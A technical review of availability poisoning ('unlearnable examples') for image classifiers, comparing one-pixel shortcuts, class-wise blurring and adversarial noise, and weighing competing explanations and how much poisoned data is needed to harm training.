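In *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues changed a single pixel in each image. They used the same position and colour for all the images in a class, so every ship image might have a yellow dot near the top left corner. The budget limits how many pixels can change, but not how much each one changes.

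Wu and colleagues choose the dot using only the images, without a model. They consider all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image and eight colours, with red, green and blue each at zero or maximum, which gives 8,192 candidates per class. Each candidate's score is the average size of the change it makes to the class's images, divided by the variance of that size. A high score means that the dot differs from the pixels it replaces by a large and consistent amount.

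The clean test accuracy was 15.56% for a ResNet-18, 11.45% for a DenseNet-121 and 22.19% for LeNet-5, a small early network. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68%.

The search makes a difference. With a random position and colour for each class, accuracy averaged 50.67% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 11.29 points. Position matters more than colour. Accuracy was 46.22% when each class kept its chosen position but the colour varied, and 85.34% when each class kept a fixed colour but the position varied. Changing three pixels instead of one lowered accuracy to 9.74%.

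### Class-specific blurring

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the images in each class with that class's own filter instead of adding noise. For CIFAR-10, the filter is a 3 × 3 grid. One randomly chosen entry is 1, and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3, generated from a secret seed. The poisoner convolves each image with its class's filter and divides by the largest resulting value to bring the pixels back into range. The upper limit of 0.3, called the blur parameter, is the only limit on the change, as there is no norm budget. The eight smaller entries sum to 1.2 on average, so together they usually contribute slightly more to each new pixel than the entry of 1 does.

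A ResNet-18 trained on images blurred with a different filter for each class reached 18.48% test accuracy, compared with 94.66% after clean training. When Sadasivan and colleagues blurred every class with the same filter, accuracy was 90.47%, so the loss of detail explains very little of the damage. The poisoned network classified 99.91% of test images correctly when each was blurred with its own class's filter, and 2.53% when the classes swapped filters. On 100 ImageNet classes, 9 × 9 filters with a blur parameter of 0.06 reduced accuracy from 80.66% to 8.96%.

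In their comparison on CIFAR-10, blurring did more damage than error-maximising noise but less than error-minimising noise. They took the figures for both kinds of noise from an earlier paper by Fu and colleagues. Fang and colleagues give identical figures, so the two comparisons probably report the same measurements and shouldn't count as independent tests.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) recovered much of the accuracy lost to the blur with sharpening and frequency filtering, in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*. Sadasivan and colleagues were therefore too optimistic in arguing that a trainer can't reverse the blur without the secret filters or the original images.

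### Cost, knowledge and the trainer's network

| Poison | Limit on the change | Clean test accuracy, ResNet-18 | Time to poison CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable patches | ℓ2 norm of 1.30 | 13.54% | Under 3 seconds |
| Autoregressive noise | ℓ2 norm of 1 | 11.75% | 11-hour search, needed once |
| One-pixel shortcut | One pixel, any colour | 15.56% | About 30 seconds |
| Class-specific blurring | 3 × 3 filter, blur parameter 0.3 | 18.48% | 10.8 seconds |
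| Error-minimising noise | 8/255 per value | 19.93% | 24 to 58 minutes |
| Error-maximising noise | 8/255 per value | 6.25% | 30 minutes to 6 hours |

Fixed patterns clearly take much less computation, although the times come from different papers and machines, and the six-hour run used four graphics cards. The gap is wider for large images. On the ImageNet subset, Yu and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds to make their patches and more than 28,000 seconds, nearly eight hours, to make error-minimising noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses a surrogate, but only a linear classifier.

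Fixed patterns also require less knowledge. A poisoner who knows the image size and the number of classes can prepare patches or autoregressive noise before seeing any images. The one-pixel search needs some example images, but not many. When Wu and colleagues searched only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and applied the chosen pixels to all of them, accuracy still fell to 32.87%.

The poisoner does need control over a whole class, or cooperation from everyone who contributes to it. If a thousand people each add a different dot to their cat photographs, no dot predicts the label "cat". Sandoval-Segura and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the poisoner runs the server where the data is stored. The problem doesn't arise in face recognition either, because each person is a separate class and can choose a pattern alone. Yu and colleagues poisoned 50 of the 10,575 identities in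 the face dataset WebFace, and the trained model recognised those people in 13.6% of clean test images, compared with over 80% for everyone else. Error-minimising noise did about as well, at roughly 16%, but computing it required pictures of another 100 people.

Fixed patterns transfer between networks better than surrogate-based noise in some tests, but making a poison without a surrogate doesn't guarantee that it works on every network. Wu and colleagues computed error-minimising noise on a ResNet-18 and got 19.58% accuracy on that architecture but between 23.72% and 27.60% on five others. The one-pixel shortcut did more damage to all six. The vision transformer tested by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached about 41% with either kind of surrogate-based noise, more than twice its score with autoregressive noise. But random class-wise noise, which also needs no surrogate, hardly affected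 some networks. The patches lowered VGG-11's accuracy about as much as error-minimising noise did, to just under 30% in both cases.

### Why the budgets are hard to compare

A limit of 8/255 per value caps how much any one value can change, while an ℓ2 limit caps the total change and lets the poisoner concentrate it in a few pixels. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 adds a faint texture to the whole picture and gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same norm, √3 or about 1.73.

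Norms are therefore a poor guide to visibility. A person may see the dot on a plain background but miss it on a busy one. Autoregressive noise has a smaller norm than either, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out a faint blue check pattern it leaves in the background of one horse photograph. Blurring is visible at the settings used, but Sadasivan and colleagues note that ordinary photographs can be blurred too, so a single blurred image is weak evidence of poisoning.

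The choice of norm can also change which poison looks stronger. At an ℓ2 norm of 1, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 11.75% accuracy with autoregressive noise, 16.84% with error-maximising noise and 26.94% with error-minimising noise. When they scaled the autoregressive noise down so that no value changed by more than 8/255, accuracy rose to 20.49%. That is close to what Huang and colleagues found for error-minimising noise under the same limit, and far above what Fowl and colleagues reported for error-maximising noise. Simple scaling may not be the best way to fit autoregressive noise within that limit, but clipping the large values would break the rule that makes the noise work.

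## Why a network fits the poison and fails on clean data

With poisons made in very different ways, a network fits the training images but fails on clean ones. Researchers have proposed several causes, often to explain one kind of poison, and experiments support some of them much better than others.

### Too little gradient to learn from

Huang and colleagues theorised that error-minimising noise works by leaving the network almost no gradient. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the output for the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The gradient is 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, which is 900 times smaller.

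This can't be the whole explanation. The noise lowers the surrogate's loss, but the trainer starts with a different network and random weights, so the loss and gradients are large at first. The network must learn something to reduce the loss, and the theory doesn't explain what it learns.

Other poisons fit the theory even less well. Fowl and colleagues used noise that raises the surrogate's loss, and they confirmed that the trainer's network still reached a low training loss on it. Fixed patterns such as patches and dots also reduce accuracy, though nobody minimised a loss to make them.

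The theory better explains the later part of training. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found that networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images ended with smaller weights than a network trained on clean images. They inferred that the poisoned networks had received smaller updates, as one would expect if the loss fell quickly and the gradients then became small.

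### Patterns that a linear model can separate

The network may well learn the noise first. Yu and colleagues subtracted the original images from the poisoned ones, gave each piece of noise the label of its image, and fitted a linear model to the noise. The model reached 100% training accuracy on noise from DeepConfuse, the neural tangent attack, error-minimisation and class-targeted error-maximisation, and 91.5% on untargeted error-maximising noise. A linear model fitted to clean CIFAR-10 images reached only 49.9%. None of the attacks was designed to produce noise that a linear model could separate by class.

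The noise does not seem to be linearly separable merely because the surrogates used ReLU, an activation function that makes a network piecewise linear. When Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth function, and recomputed the error-minimising and error-maximising noise, a linear model still fitted between 92.7% and 100% of it.

Yu and colleagues designed synthetic patches to be linearly separable, and the patches were an effective poison. This is better evidence that separability makes poisons work than finding it in all these poisons, because a shared property need not be the cause. Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is sufficient for an availability attack, but their separable per-pixel noise failed under random cropping and flipping, so the pattern also has to survive whatever the trainer does to the images.

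The noise doesn't have to be linearly separable for the poison to work, either. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on eleven poisons. A linear model fitted at least 99.93% of the noise from ten of them, but only 39.58% of the noise from the eleventh, the researchers' own autoregressive poison. That noise was harder to separate than clean photographs, of which a linear model fitted 53.88%. A ResNet-18 trained on the autoregressive poison still scored only 13.77% on clean images.

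This result rules out linear separability as the general cause, but it is compatible with a looser version of the shortcut theory. A convolution filter can detect the autoregressive rule exactly, so the noise is simple for a convolutional network, though not for a linear model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest simplicity as a better criterion. But nobody has defined simplicity independently of the network, so we may call a pattern simple just because a network learned it.

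### How a shortcut can leave the true feature unlearned

A small example shows how a shortcut and a vanishing gradient can work together. The numbers are an invented illustration, not an experiment.

A linear classifier has to distinguish y = +1 from y = −1. Each training example has a true feature equal to y, a planted feature equal to 10y, and 100 irrelevant features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The classifier's output is

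w · y + v · 10y + Σ uⱼzⱼ,

where w and v start at zero and the irrelevant weights uⱼ start at random values with a standard deviation of 0.1. The trainer has plenty of data and minimises the logistic loss by gradient descent in small steps.

The gradient for w or v is proportional to the size of its feature. The planted feature is ten times as large as the other, so v stays ten times as large as w, and the planted feature contributes a hundred times as much to the output. When w reaches 0.05, v is 0.5, and the two features together move the output by 5.05 towards the correct label. The irrelevant features add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, because √100 × 0.1 = 1. The average training loss is then about 0.01.

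Clean data lacks the planted feature. The true feature moves the output by 0.05 in the right direction and the irrelevant features move it by about 1 in a random direction, so the classifier is right about 52% of the time.

More training hardly helps, because the gradient on w has fallen from 0.5 at the start to about 0.01. When the loss reaches 0.001, w has risen only to about 0.07, and clean accuracy is about 53%.

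| Training data | w at a training loss of 0.01 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No planted feature | About 4.6 | Nearly 100% |
| Planted feature | About 0.05 | About 52% |
| Planted feature, no irrelevant features | About 0.05 | 100% |

In the last row the classifier relies just as heavily on the planted feature but makes no mistakes on clean data. Its output there is only 0.05, a probability of 51%, but the sign is always right because nothing interferes with the true feature. A shortcut alone therefore doesn't guarantee chance accuracy. Something else must also outweigh the little the model has learned about the true feature, and in this example the random starting weights do.

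The example also helps answer an objection to the shortcut theory. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise. Its accuracy on clean images was 32.09%, down from 39.13% after clean training, while a ResNet-18's fell from 94.45% to 24.17%. They argue that a linear shortcut doesn't explain why the deep network loses so much more accuracy. But a linear model can rely on a shortcut and still keep a small, correctly signed weight on real features. The results do show that the theory is incomplete, since separability alone doesn't predict how much accuracy a given network will lose.

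### Real features under the wrong labels

Patches and dots are meaningless patterns. Error-maximising noise works differently, and the evidence for how is unusually direct.

Fowl and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on the clean originals of its poisoned training images. It classified 99.99% of the poisoned images correctly but 6.16% of the originals, almost the same as its accuracy on the clean test set. The other four architectures they tried gave similar results, correctly classifying at least 99.94% of the poisoned images and between 6.15% and 10.98% of the originals.

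A network that had simply overfitted should do better on the clean originals of its training photographs than on new photographs, but this one failed equally on both. The noise changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, so removing it is an equally small change, yet it is enough to make the network fail. Fowl and colleagues describe clean training images as adversarial examples for the network trained on their poisoned versions.

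Fowl and colleagues proposed that the poisoning noise contains features that help to recognise a class other than the one on the label. Random noise within the same budget does little harm, which suggests that the poison does more than make images too unlike natural ones for a network to learn anything transferable.

To test this, they borrowed a relabelling experiment from Ilyas and colleagues. They kept the poisoned images but replaced each label with the class the surrogate assigned to the image. Test accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The new labels are wrong to a person, because a picture that still looks like a cat may now be labelled "frog". A network trained on such pairs can learn to recognise real frogs only if the noise contains something that real frogs also have.

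The content of the poisoned images evidently matters. Fowl and colleagues tested whether the surrogate's labels could convey where it draws the boundaries between classes, regardless of which images it labels. They had the surrogate label house-number digits from SVHN with CIFAR-10 classes, then trained a new network on those. The new network failed to reach a comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Describing the relabelled images as almost as good as clean ones overstates the recovery, since 75.69% is about 19 points below the 94.56% from clean training. A trainer also cannot use relabelling as a remedy, because it requires the surrogate, and training the surrogate requires the clean data.

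The network's mistakes also support this explanation. If class-targeted noise moves cat photographs towards "frog", a network trained on them should learn that frog features mean "cat" and then mistake clean frogs for cats. Fowl and colleagues found this pattern of confusions across the classes, even though the trainer's network was different from the surrogate.

This explanation and the shortcut theory are compatible. Frog features on images labelled "cat" predict the training labels perfectly, and a linear model can separate them, so they are a shortcut too. But this explanation applies to fewer poisons than the shortcut theory, because some poisons add patterns, such as a yellow dot, that aren't features of any CIFAR-10 class.

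### Why some poisons push accuracy below chance

Error-maximising noise can cause systematic errors that push accuracy below chance, because clean test images contain the features that the network learned to misread. For example, the network has learned to label frog features "cat", so it can mistake a clean frog for a cat. If the network followed these features on every test image, its accuracy would be 0%, because the class-targeted attack maps every class to a different one. The measured accuracy of 7.25% is between 0% and chance. A dot doesn't appear in clean images, so it can't lead the network to a particular wrong answer for each class.

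The linear example can show this too. Suppose the planted feature equals −y in clean data, instead of being absent, because it occurs naturally in the opposite class. The poisoner changes it to 10y in the training data. The classifier learns the same weights as before, 0.05 and 0.5, but its output on clean data is now 0.05y − 0.5y plus the random part. Accuracy falls to about a third, below the one half expected by chance.

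Others who run the attack don't always get below-chance accuracy. For error-maximising noise on CIFAR-10, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 7.96%, Zhu and colleagues 11.21%, and Ye and colleagues 29.85%. The noise and the training schedule, among other things, vary between experiments, and a network that learns some correct features along with the wrong ones can score above chance.

When the poisoner alters only some classes, accuracy on those classes can also fall below chance, even if the added patterns are meaningless. Yu and colleagues added their patches to one, three or five CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on the poisoned classes was 2.7%, 0.6% and 2.9% respectively, while accuracy on the untouched classes stayed above 93%. Zhu and colleagues tried nine methods of poisoning only the aeroplane class, and accuracy on clean aeroplanes fell from 95.9% to between 0% and 4%.

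This probably happens because the network learns the untouched classes from their real features but identifies aeroplanes by the planted pattern. A clean aeroplane lacks the pattern and shares some features, such as a blue background, with birds or ships, so the network assigns it one of those labels. Not every poison has this effect. When Zhu and colleagues added autoregressive noise to one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy on that class was 90%, compared with 88% without poison. They suggest that poisoning 1% of the data was too little for some methods to work.

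### Useful features in a poisoned network

A network with low accuracy on clean data may still have learned something useful. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines these into a score for each class. If the features are good but the last layer combines them badly, accuracy will be low.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues separated the two with a method called deep feature reweighting. They trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images for 60 passes and saved the weights after each pass. For each saved version, they replaced the last layer and trained only the new layer on 5,000 clean images. The table gives the best result for each poison. As a baseline, they did the same with an untrained network, whose features were random.

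| Source of the features | Clean test accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| Error-maximising noise, class-targeted | 69.99% |
| Random class-wise noise | 66.79% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Neural tangent attack | 57.12% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70% |
| Linearly separable patches | 43.31% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56% |
| Untrained network | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09% |

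The wrong-label explanation predicts the high score for error-maximising noise. The network has learned real features and attached them to the wrong classes, so a new last layer can correct much of the damage. Its features kept improving throughout training while its clean accuracy stayed below chance.

With autoregressive and random class-wise noise, the useful features appeared early and then disappeared. Accuracy on clean data peaked early and then fell to chance. The network evidently begins to learn the pictures, then relies on the noise and loses much of what it had learned. This is worse than in the linear example, where the true feature's weight grows slowly but never shrinks.

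Class-wise error-minimising noise left the network with features about two points worse than random ones, and nearly 12 points worse with GoogLeNet. The simple version of the vanishing-gradient theory can't explain this. If the poison only stopped the network from learning, its features should have been no worse than the random ones it started with.

The results depend heavily on the architecture. A vision transformer's features beat its untrained baseline by at least 7.5 points for every poison, while GoogLeNet's fell below the baseline for several poisons. The table's figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 60 saved versions, chosen using test data.

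These figures matter more for privacy than for accuracy. A data owner who takes low accuracy on clean data as proof of protection may be wrong, because the network can still hold information about the original images. A trainer who has 5,000 clean images would do better to train on them directly. Fowl and colleagues reached 82.30% accuracy with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

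### Mutual information between clean and poisoned features

Zhu and colleagues propose a single measure for all these poisons. Mutual information is a standard measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. For quantities A and B it is

I(A, B) = ∫ log( dP_AB / d(P_A × P_B) ) dP_AB,

where P_AB is their joint distribution and P_A × P_B is what the joint distribution would be if they were independent. It is zero when they are independent and grows as they become more closely related.

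Let X be a clean image, X′ its poisoned version, and g the part of the trained network that computes features. Zhu and colleagues claim that effective poisons reduce the mutual information I(g(X), g(X′)). The features of the poisoned image then carry less information about those of the clean one, so what the last layer learns from poisoned features is less useful for clean ones.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for features with hundreds of dimensions. Zhu and colleagues therefore projected the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimated the mutual information along each with a histogram, and averaged the results. The average is a related quantity called sliced mutual information. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend.

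| Training data, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, ResNet-18 | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 0.7122 |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.6747 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 0.6400 |
| Neural tangent attack | 23.11% | 0.6126 |
| Error-maximising noise | 11.21% | 0.5871 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.41% | 0.5622 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own poison | 9.95% | 0.4969 |

Across all ten kinds of noise tested, the rank correlation between the loss of accuracy and the loss of mutual information was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the poisons. The correlation between the loss of accuracy and linear separability was 0.03 when the linear model was fitted to the noise alone and 0.28 when it was fitted to the poisoned images.

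The comparison isn't quite fair. The figure of 0.78 includes random noise, which does no harm and is easy to rank last, while the separability figures leave it out. Recalculating from the published numbers without random noise gives 0.70. Also excluding the paper's own poison, which was built to minimise mutual information, gives 0.57 for the remaining eight. A correlation of that size among eight items could easily be due to chance. Separability is also at a disadvantage because most of the poisons score close to 100% on it.

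Zhu and colleagues provide evidence from an intervention, which is stronger than a correlation. They added a term that lowers mutual information to the error-minimising objective. The estimated mutual information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336, and the clean accuracy of a network trained on the new noise fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. Adding the same term to the error-maximising objective lowered accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%. Their own poison pulls the features of each class closer together and pushes different classes apart, which one of their theorems connects to lower mutual information. It reduced accuracy to about chance on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (1.17%) and a 100-class ImageNet subset (1.03%).

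Their other theoretical result says less about the cause than it may appear to. Under assumptions that include normally distributed features, they prove that

R_clean ≤ R_poisoned − 4I(Z, Z′) + 4H(Y) + ½d(Z, Z′),

where R_clean and R_poisoned are the model's expected errors on clean and poisoned data, Z and Z′ are the clean and poisoned features, H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, and d measures how different the two feature distributions are. Lower mutual information raises this upper limit on the clean error, but a higher limit doesn't force the error itself to rise. With ten equally common classes, 4H(Y) is about 9.2. If the error is a rate between 0 and 1, the bound therefore tells us nothing unless the mutual information exceeds about 2.05.

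The results that fit the theory least well come from the paper's tests of adversarial training, which re-perturbs the inputs at every step. With ordinary training, error-minimising noise lowered the estimated mutual information by 0.0722 and accuracy by 70 points. With adversarial training, it lowered mutual information by almost the same amount, 0.0731, but accuracy by only half a point. Mutual information may be a useful guide for designing poisons, but the same reduction in it can accompany very different losses of accuracy.

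### Sharpness of the loss landscape

Ye and colleagues look at the training process instead of the features. They argue that poisoned data make the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of the network's weights, flat for most of the network. Where the landscape is flat, a small change in the weights has little effect on the loss, so updates achieve little.

Their measure, Sharpness-Aware Learnability, is the largest change in training loss that a small change to one layer's weights can cause:

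SAL(θₗ, ε, t) = max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of |L(θₗ + v) − L(θₗ)|.

Here θₗ stands for the weights of layer l after t passes over the data, and the other layers stay fixed. Ye and colleagues set ε to 0.05 and used ten steps to search for the worst change v.

They then turned this into a score for a whole dataset, the Unlearnable Distance. They sorted the values from a cleanly trained network into a high and a low group and put a threshold midway between the group averages. Weights with values above the threshold count as "learnable". The score is the average number of learnable weights during training on poisoned data, divided by the same average for clean data. A score near 0 means that the poison has flattened the landscape, and a score of 1 means that it has made no difference.

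| Poison | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance | ImageNet-100 accuracy | ImageNet-100 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel shortcut | 11.98% | 0.157 | 3.30% | 1.430 |
| Error-minimising noise | 26.52% | 0.187 | 1.20% | 0.011 |
| DeepConfuse | 18.51% | 0.301 | 5.00% | 1.828 |
| Linearly separable patches | 10.23% | 0.343 | 4.40% | 1.796 |
| Error-maximising noise | 29.85% | 1.639 | 1.20% | 2.269 |

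On CIFAR-10, error-maximising noise differs from the other poisons. Ye and colleagues conclude that the network keeps learning throughout but learns the wrong features, and that such data aren't truly unlearnable. The first conclusion agrees well with the relabelling and reweighting experiments. The second depends on how "unlearnable" is defined, and it makes little difference to a trainer whose model fails either way.

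The ImageNet results are a serious problem for flatness as a general cause. All but one of the ImageNet poisons had a distance well above 1, so the landscape was sharper than in clean training, but accuracy was still 5% or lower. Ye and colleagues suggest that the richer images may make it harder for the network to learn useful features from poisoned samples. Even if they are right, a network can fail on clean data without a flat landscape.

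The paper's comparison between architectures also appears to contain an error. It lists a distance of 0.340 for the one-pixel shortcut on a ResNet-50, which results from dividing by the clean count for a ResNet-18. Dividing by the ResNet-50's own clean count, as the paper's definition requires, gives 1.64, which is above 1 rather than below it.

Even on CIFAR-10, flatness could be a symptom of fast fitting. In the linear example, once the loss is close to zero, small changes in the weights barely affect it, whichever feature reduced it. A network that fits a poison quickly would therefore spend more of the training run where the loss is flat, and the poison's distance, averaged over the run, would be low.

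Ye and colleagues also found that error-minimising noise, the one-pixel shortcut and autoregressive noise had about as little effect as random noise when networks were trained on several tasks at once. This was true even for scene classification, which they combined with depth estimation and other tasks using Taskonomy, a dataset that labels the same images for many tasks. Ye and colleagues attribute the result mainly to conflicts between the tasks. The shortcut theory suggests another reason. A dot that identifies the type of room carries no information about how far away each object is, so the network still has to learn from the picture to estimate depth, and the features it learns may also help it classify the scene.

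## Estimating exposure: how much of the data must be poisoned

Most of the results so far come from training sets in which the poisoner altered every image. A trainer who combines several sources will rarely have only poisoned images, and a modest amount of clean data greatly changes the outcome.

Huang and colleagues added sample-wise error-minimising noise to a randomly chosen share of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18 on the whole set. Clean test accuracy was 19.93% with every image poisoned, 86.85% with 80% poisoned and 93.10% with 40% poisoned. Training on only the clean 20% gave 84.30%, so adding 40,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones raised accuracy by about two and a half points.

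Fowl and colleagues ran the same comparison with error-maximising noise. Each cell below shows the accuracy after training on clean and poisoned images together, then the accuracy after training on the clean images alone.

| Share poisoned | Error-minimising, CIFAR-10 | Error-maximising, CIFAR-10 | Error-maximising, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% / 93.75% | 93.65% / 93.90% | 63.95% / 64.65% |
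| 40% | 93.10% / 92.56% | – | – |
| 50% | – | 92.20% / 92.48% | 61.20% / 62.79% |
| 60% | 91.90% / 89.77% | – | – |
| 80% | 86.85% / 84.30% | 88.23% / 87.90% | 54.24% / 53.48% |
| 90% | – | 85.34% / 82.30% | 47.81% / 45.18% |

The poisoned images add little, but they don't stop the network from learning from the clean ones. Fowl and colleagues say that their poison often pushes accuracy below what the clean data alone would give. It did so in four of their eight comparisons, by 0.25 to 1.59 points. When clean images were scarce, the poisoned ones helped slightly.

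Poisoning therefore harms the trainer mainly by reducing the amount of usable data, and the effect on accuracy depends on the task. Training on a tenth of the clean images instead of all of them lowers test accuracy by about 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on ImageNet.

The earlier linear example of shortcuts also shows why clean data has this effect. When the average loss on poisoned examples has fallen to 0.01, the loss on a clean example, which lacks the planted feature, is still nearly 0.8. Clean examples therefore keep raising the weight of the true feature after the poisoned ones have almost stopped contributing. If a fifth of the examples are clean, the gradient on that weight is about ten times what it would be with poisoned examples alone.

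These tests change the share of clean images and their number together, so they can't show which matters more. None of them poisons more than 90% of the images. On CIFAR-10, the collapse in test accuracy happens somewhere between 5,000 clean images and none.

### Fractions tested in 2026

Newer poisons have the same weakness. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports results for six earlier methods on CIFAR-10, with the poisoned share of the data ranging from 10% to 90%. With half the data poisoned, accuracy was between 88.74% and 90.01% for all six. With 90% poisoned, accuracy ranged from 70.37% for error-minimising noise to 82.47% for Self-Ensemble Protection.

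That comparison has no clean-only control, so it is hard to tell whether the poison did harm or the network had too few clean images. Fowl and colleagues' noise gave 80.40% accuracy here, about five points less than they measured at the same share, so the training set-up probably explains part of the drop. Accuracy with error-minimising noise was ten points lower still, and this noise may do some real harm when clean data is scarce.

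Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, did include the control of training on the clean images alone, though they started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. With 90% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the clean 10% alone gave 67.57% test accuracy. Adding the poisoned images raised this to 77.28% when the poison was error-minimising noise, and to 71.88% when it was their own poison, designed for pre-trained networks. Their poison reduced accuracy to 14.40% when it covered the whole training set. When it covered 10% to 30%, accuracy was below the control, but by about half a point at most.

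*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) judges a poison by how close the accuracy of a model trained on the mixture is to that of one trained on the clean share alone, and reports that its own poison comes closest for most mixing proportions. This standard is sensible for an owner who wants their own images to be useless, but a saboteur who met it would only waste the trainer's computing time.

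A small share of poisoned data can still affect a network whose accuracy is normal. Huang and colleagues added class-wise error-maximising noise to 20% of CIFAR-10, then added the noise of a wrong class to clean test images. The network predicted that wrong class more than 75% of the time, so the noise had become a backdoor trigger. Random and error-minimising noise had to be added to at least 80% of the data to work as well.

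### When a whole class is poisoned

In the experiments above, the poison is spread across all the classes. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at random, about 1,000 of the 5,000 bird photographs are still clean, and the network can learn what a bird looks like from those.

Huang and colleagues also poisoned all 5,000 bird images and left the other 45,000 images alone. Although this was only 10% of the training set, the network failed on clean bird images, because clean images of other classes can't make up for missing clean images of birds. Class-wise noise made it put almost all of them in other classes, and sample-wise noise was somewhat less effective. The network still recognised the other nine classes and didn't mistake them for birds. The result was similar when they poisoned aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks together, using noise computed on ImageNet, and the other six classes were again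 unaffected.

A class can be vulnerable even if it comes from another dataset. When Huang and colleagues added poisoned ship images from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 as an extra class, accuracy on clean ship images reached about 60% early in training and then collapsed. They suspect that the network first recognised ships by features shared with other classes.

Overall accuracy can hide damage confined to one class, so the trainer needs to check accuracy class by class. If a model gets every example of one class wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most ten points when there are ten equally common classes. With a hundred classes it falls by at most one point, which a trainer could easily put down to chance.

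Poisoning can still work when two poisoners split a class between them. Huang and colleagues computed two separate sets of class-wise noise and gave each CIFAR-10 image one or the other at random, to imitate users who protect their pictures independently. Test accuracy was 25.41%, compared with 16.42% for a single set.

### Faces

A person who alters all their own photographs poisons a whole class of a face-recognition dataset, as in the WebFace test of linearly separable patches described earlier. Huang and colleagues had already run a similar test with error-minimising noise. Their model recognised the 50 protected people in 16% of their clean test photographs and the other 10,525 people in 86% of theirs. If everyone had the same number of test photographs, overall accuracy would be about 85.7%, so the company training the model would hardly notice.

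Fowl and colleagues reduced the figure for protected people to 8% with class-targeted error-maximising noise at the same budget. They computed the noise with a network already trained on WebFace. This surrogate may partly explain the better result, and an ordinary user is unlikely to have one.

Both results assume that the trainer has no clean photographs of the protected people. But someone who starts poisoning their photographs today may already have years of clean ones online. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that even a minority of clean photographs would restore much of the model's ability to recognise that person, though neither group tested this on faces.

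Face verification is harder to prevent. The system compares the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, who need not appear in the training data. When Huang and colleagues poisoned the photographs of the same 50 people, verification still worked well on them, though less well than on the others. They note that 2,622 clean identities, about a quarter of WebFace, are enough to train a good feature extractor.

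Poisoning all of WebFace did prevent verification. The area under the ROC curve, the usual score for this task, fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where guessing gives 0.5. This score is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen matching pair as more similar than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. A person can therefore make a classifier fail to name them, but can't stop a company from learning to compare faces using other people's photographs.

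### Attempts to make partial poisoning work

Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, try to damage a model that also trains on clean data. They argue that earlier methods fail because the poisoner tries to raise the loss on clean images while the trainer directly lowers it on images of the same kind. Their poisoner instead tries to steer the trainer's network towards a particular set of bad weights.

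The bad weights come from a second network, called the destination model. It trains on correctly labelled clean images together with the poisoner's images under random wrong labels. The surrogate trains on the same images, but with the poisoner's changes added and the correct labels kept. After each update to the two networks, the poisoner adjusts the changes to reduce

‖θ′_des − θ′‖² / ‖θ′_des − θ_des‖²,

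where θ′_des and θ′ are the new weights of the destination model and the surrogate, and θ_des is the destination model's weights before the update. The denominator stops the measure from shrinking merely because both networks are moving less late in training. In effect, the poison imitates shuffled labels, which raise test error even when they affect only part of the data.

The method needs a large budget. These are clean test accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which scored 94.2% after clean training:

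| Budget | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

The attack barely works at the usual perturbation limit. At a limit of 25/255, about a tenth of the pixel range, it does far more damage than any of the seven older methods Yu and Sakuma tried. Those methods left accuracy between 86.4% and 93.8% with 80% of the data poisoned. With the same share poisoned, the attack also lowered accuracy on a 100-class ImageNet subset from 62.1% to 37.3%.

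The poisoned images appear to do harm beyond reducing the amount of clean data. When the poisoner knew which clean images the trainer had, accuracy with 80% of the data poisoned was 57.8%. Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues got between 84% and 88% from the same number of clean images alone, so keeping the poisoned images could lower accuracy by more than 25 points. The training set-ups differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

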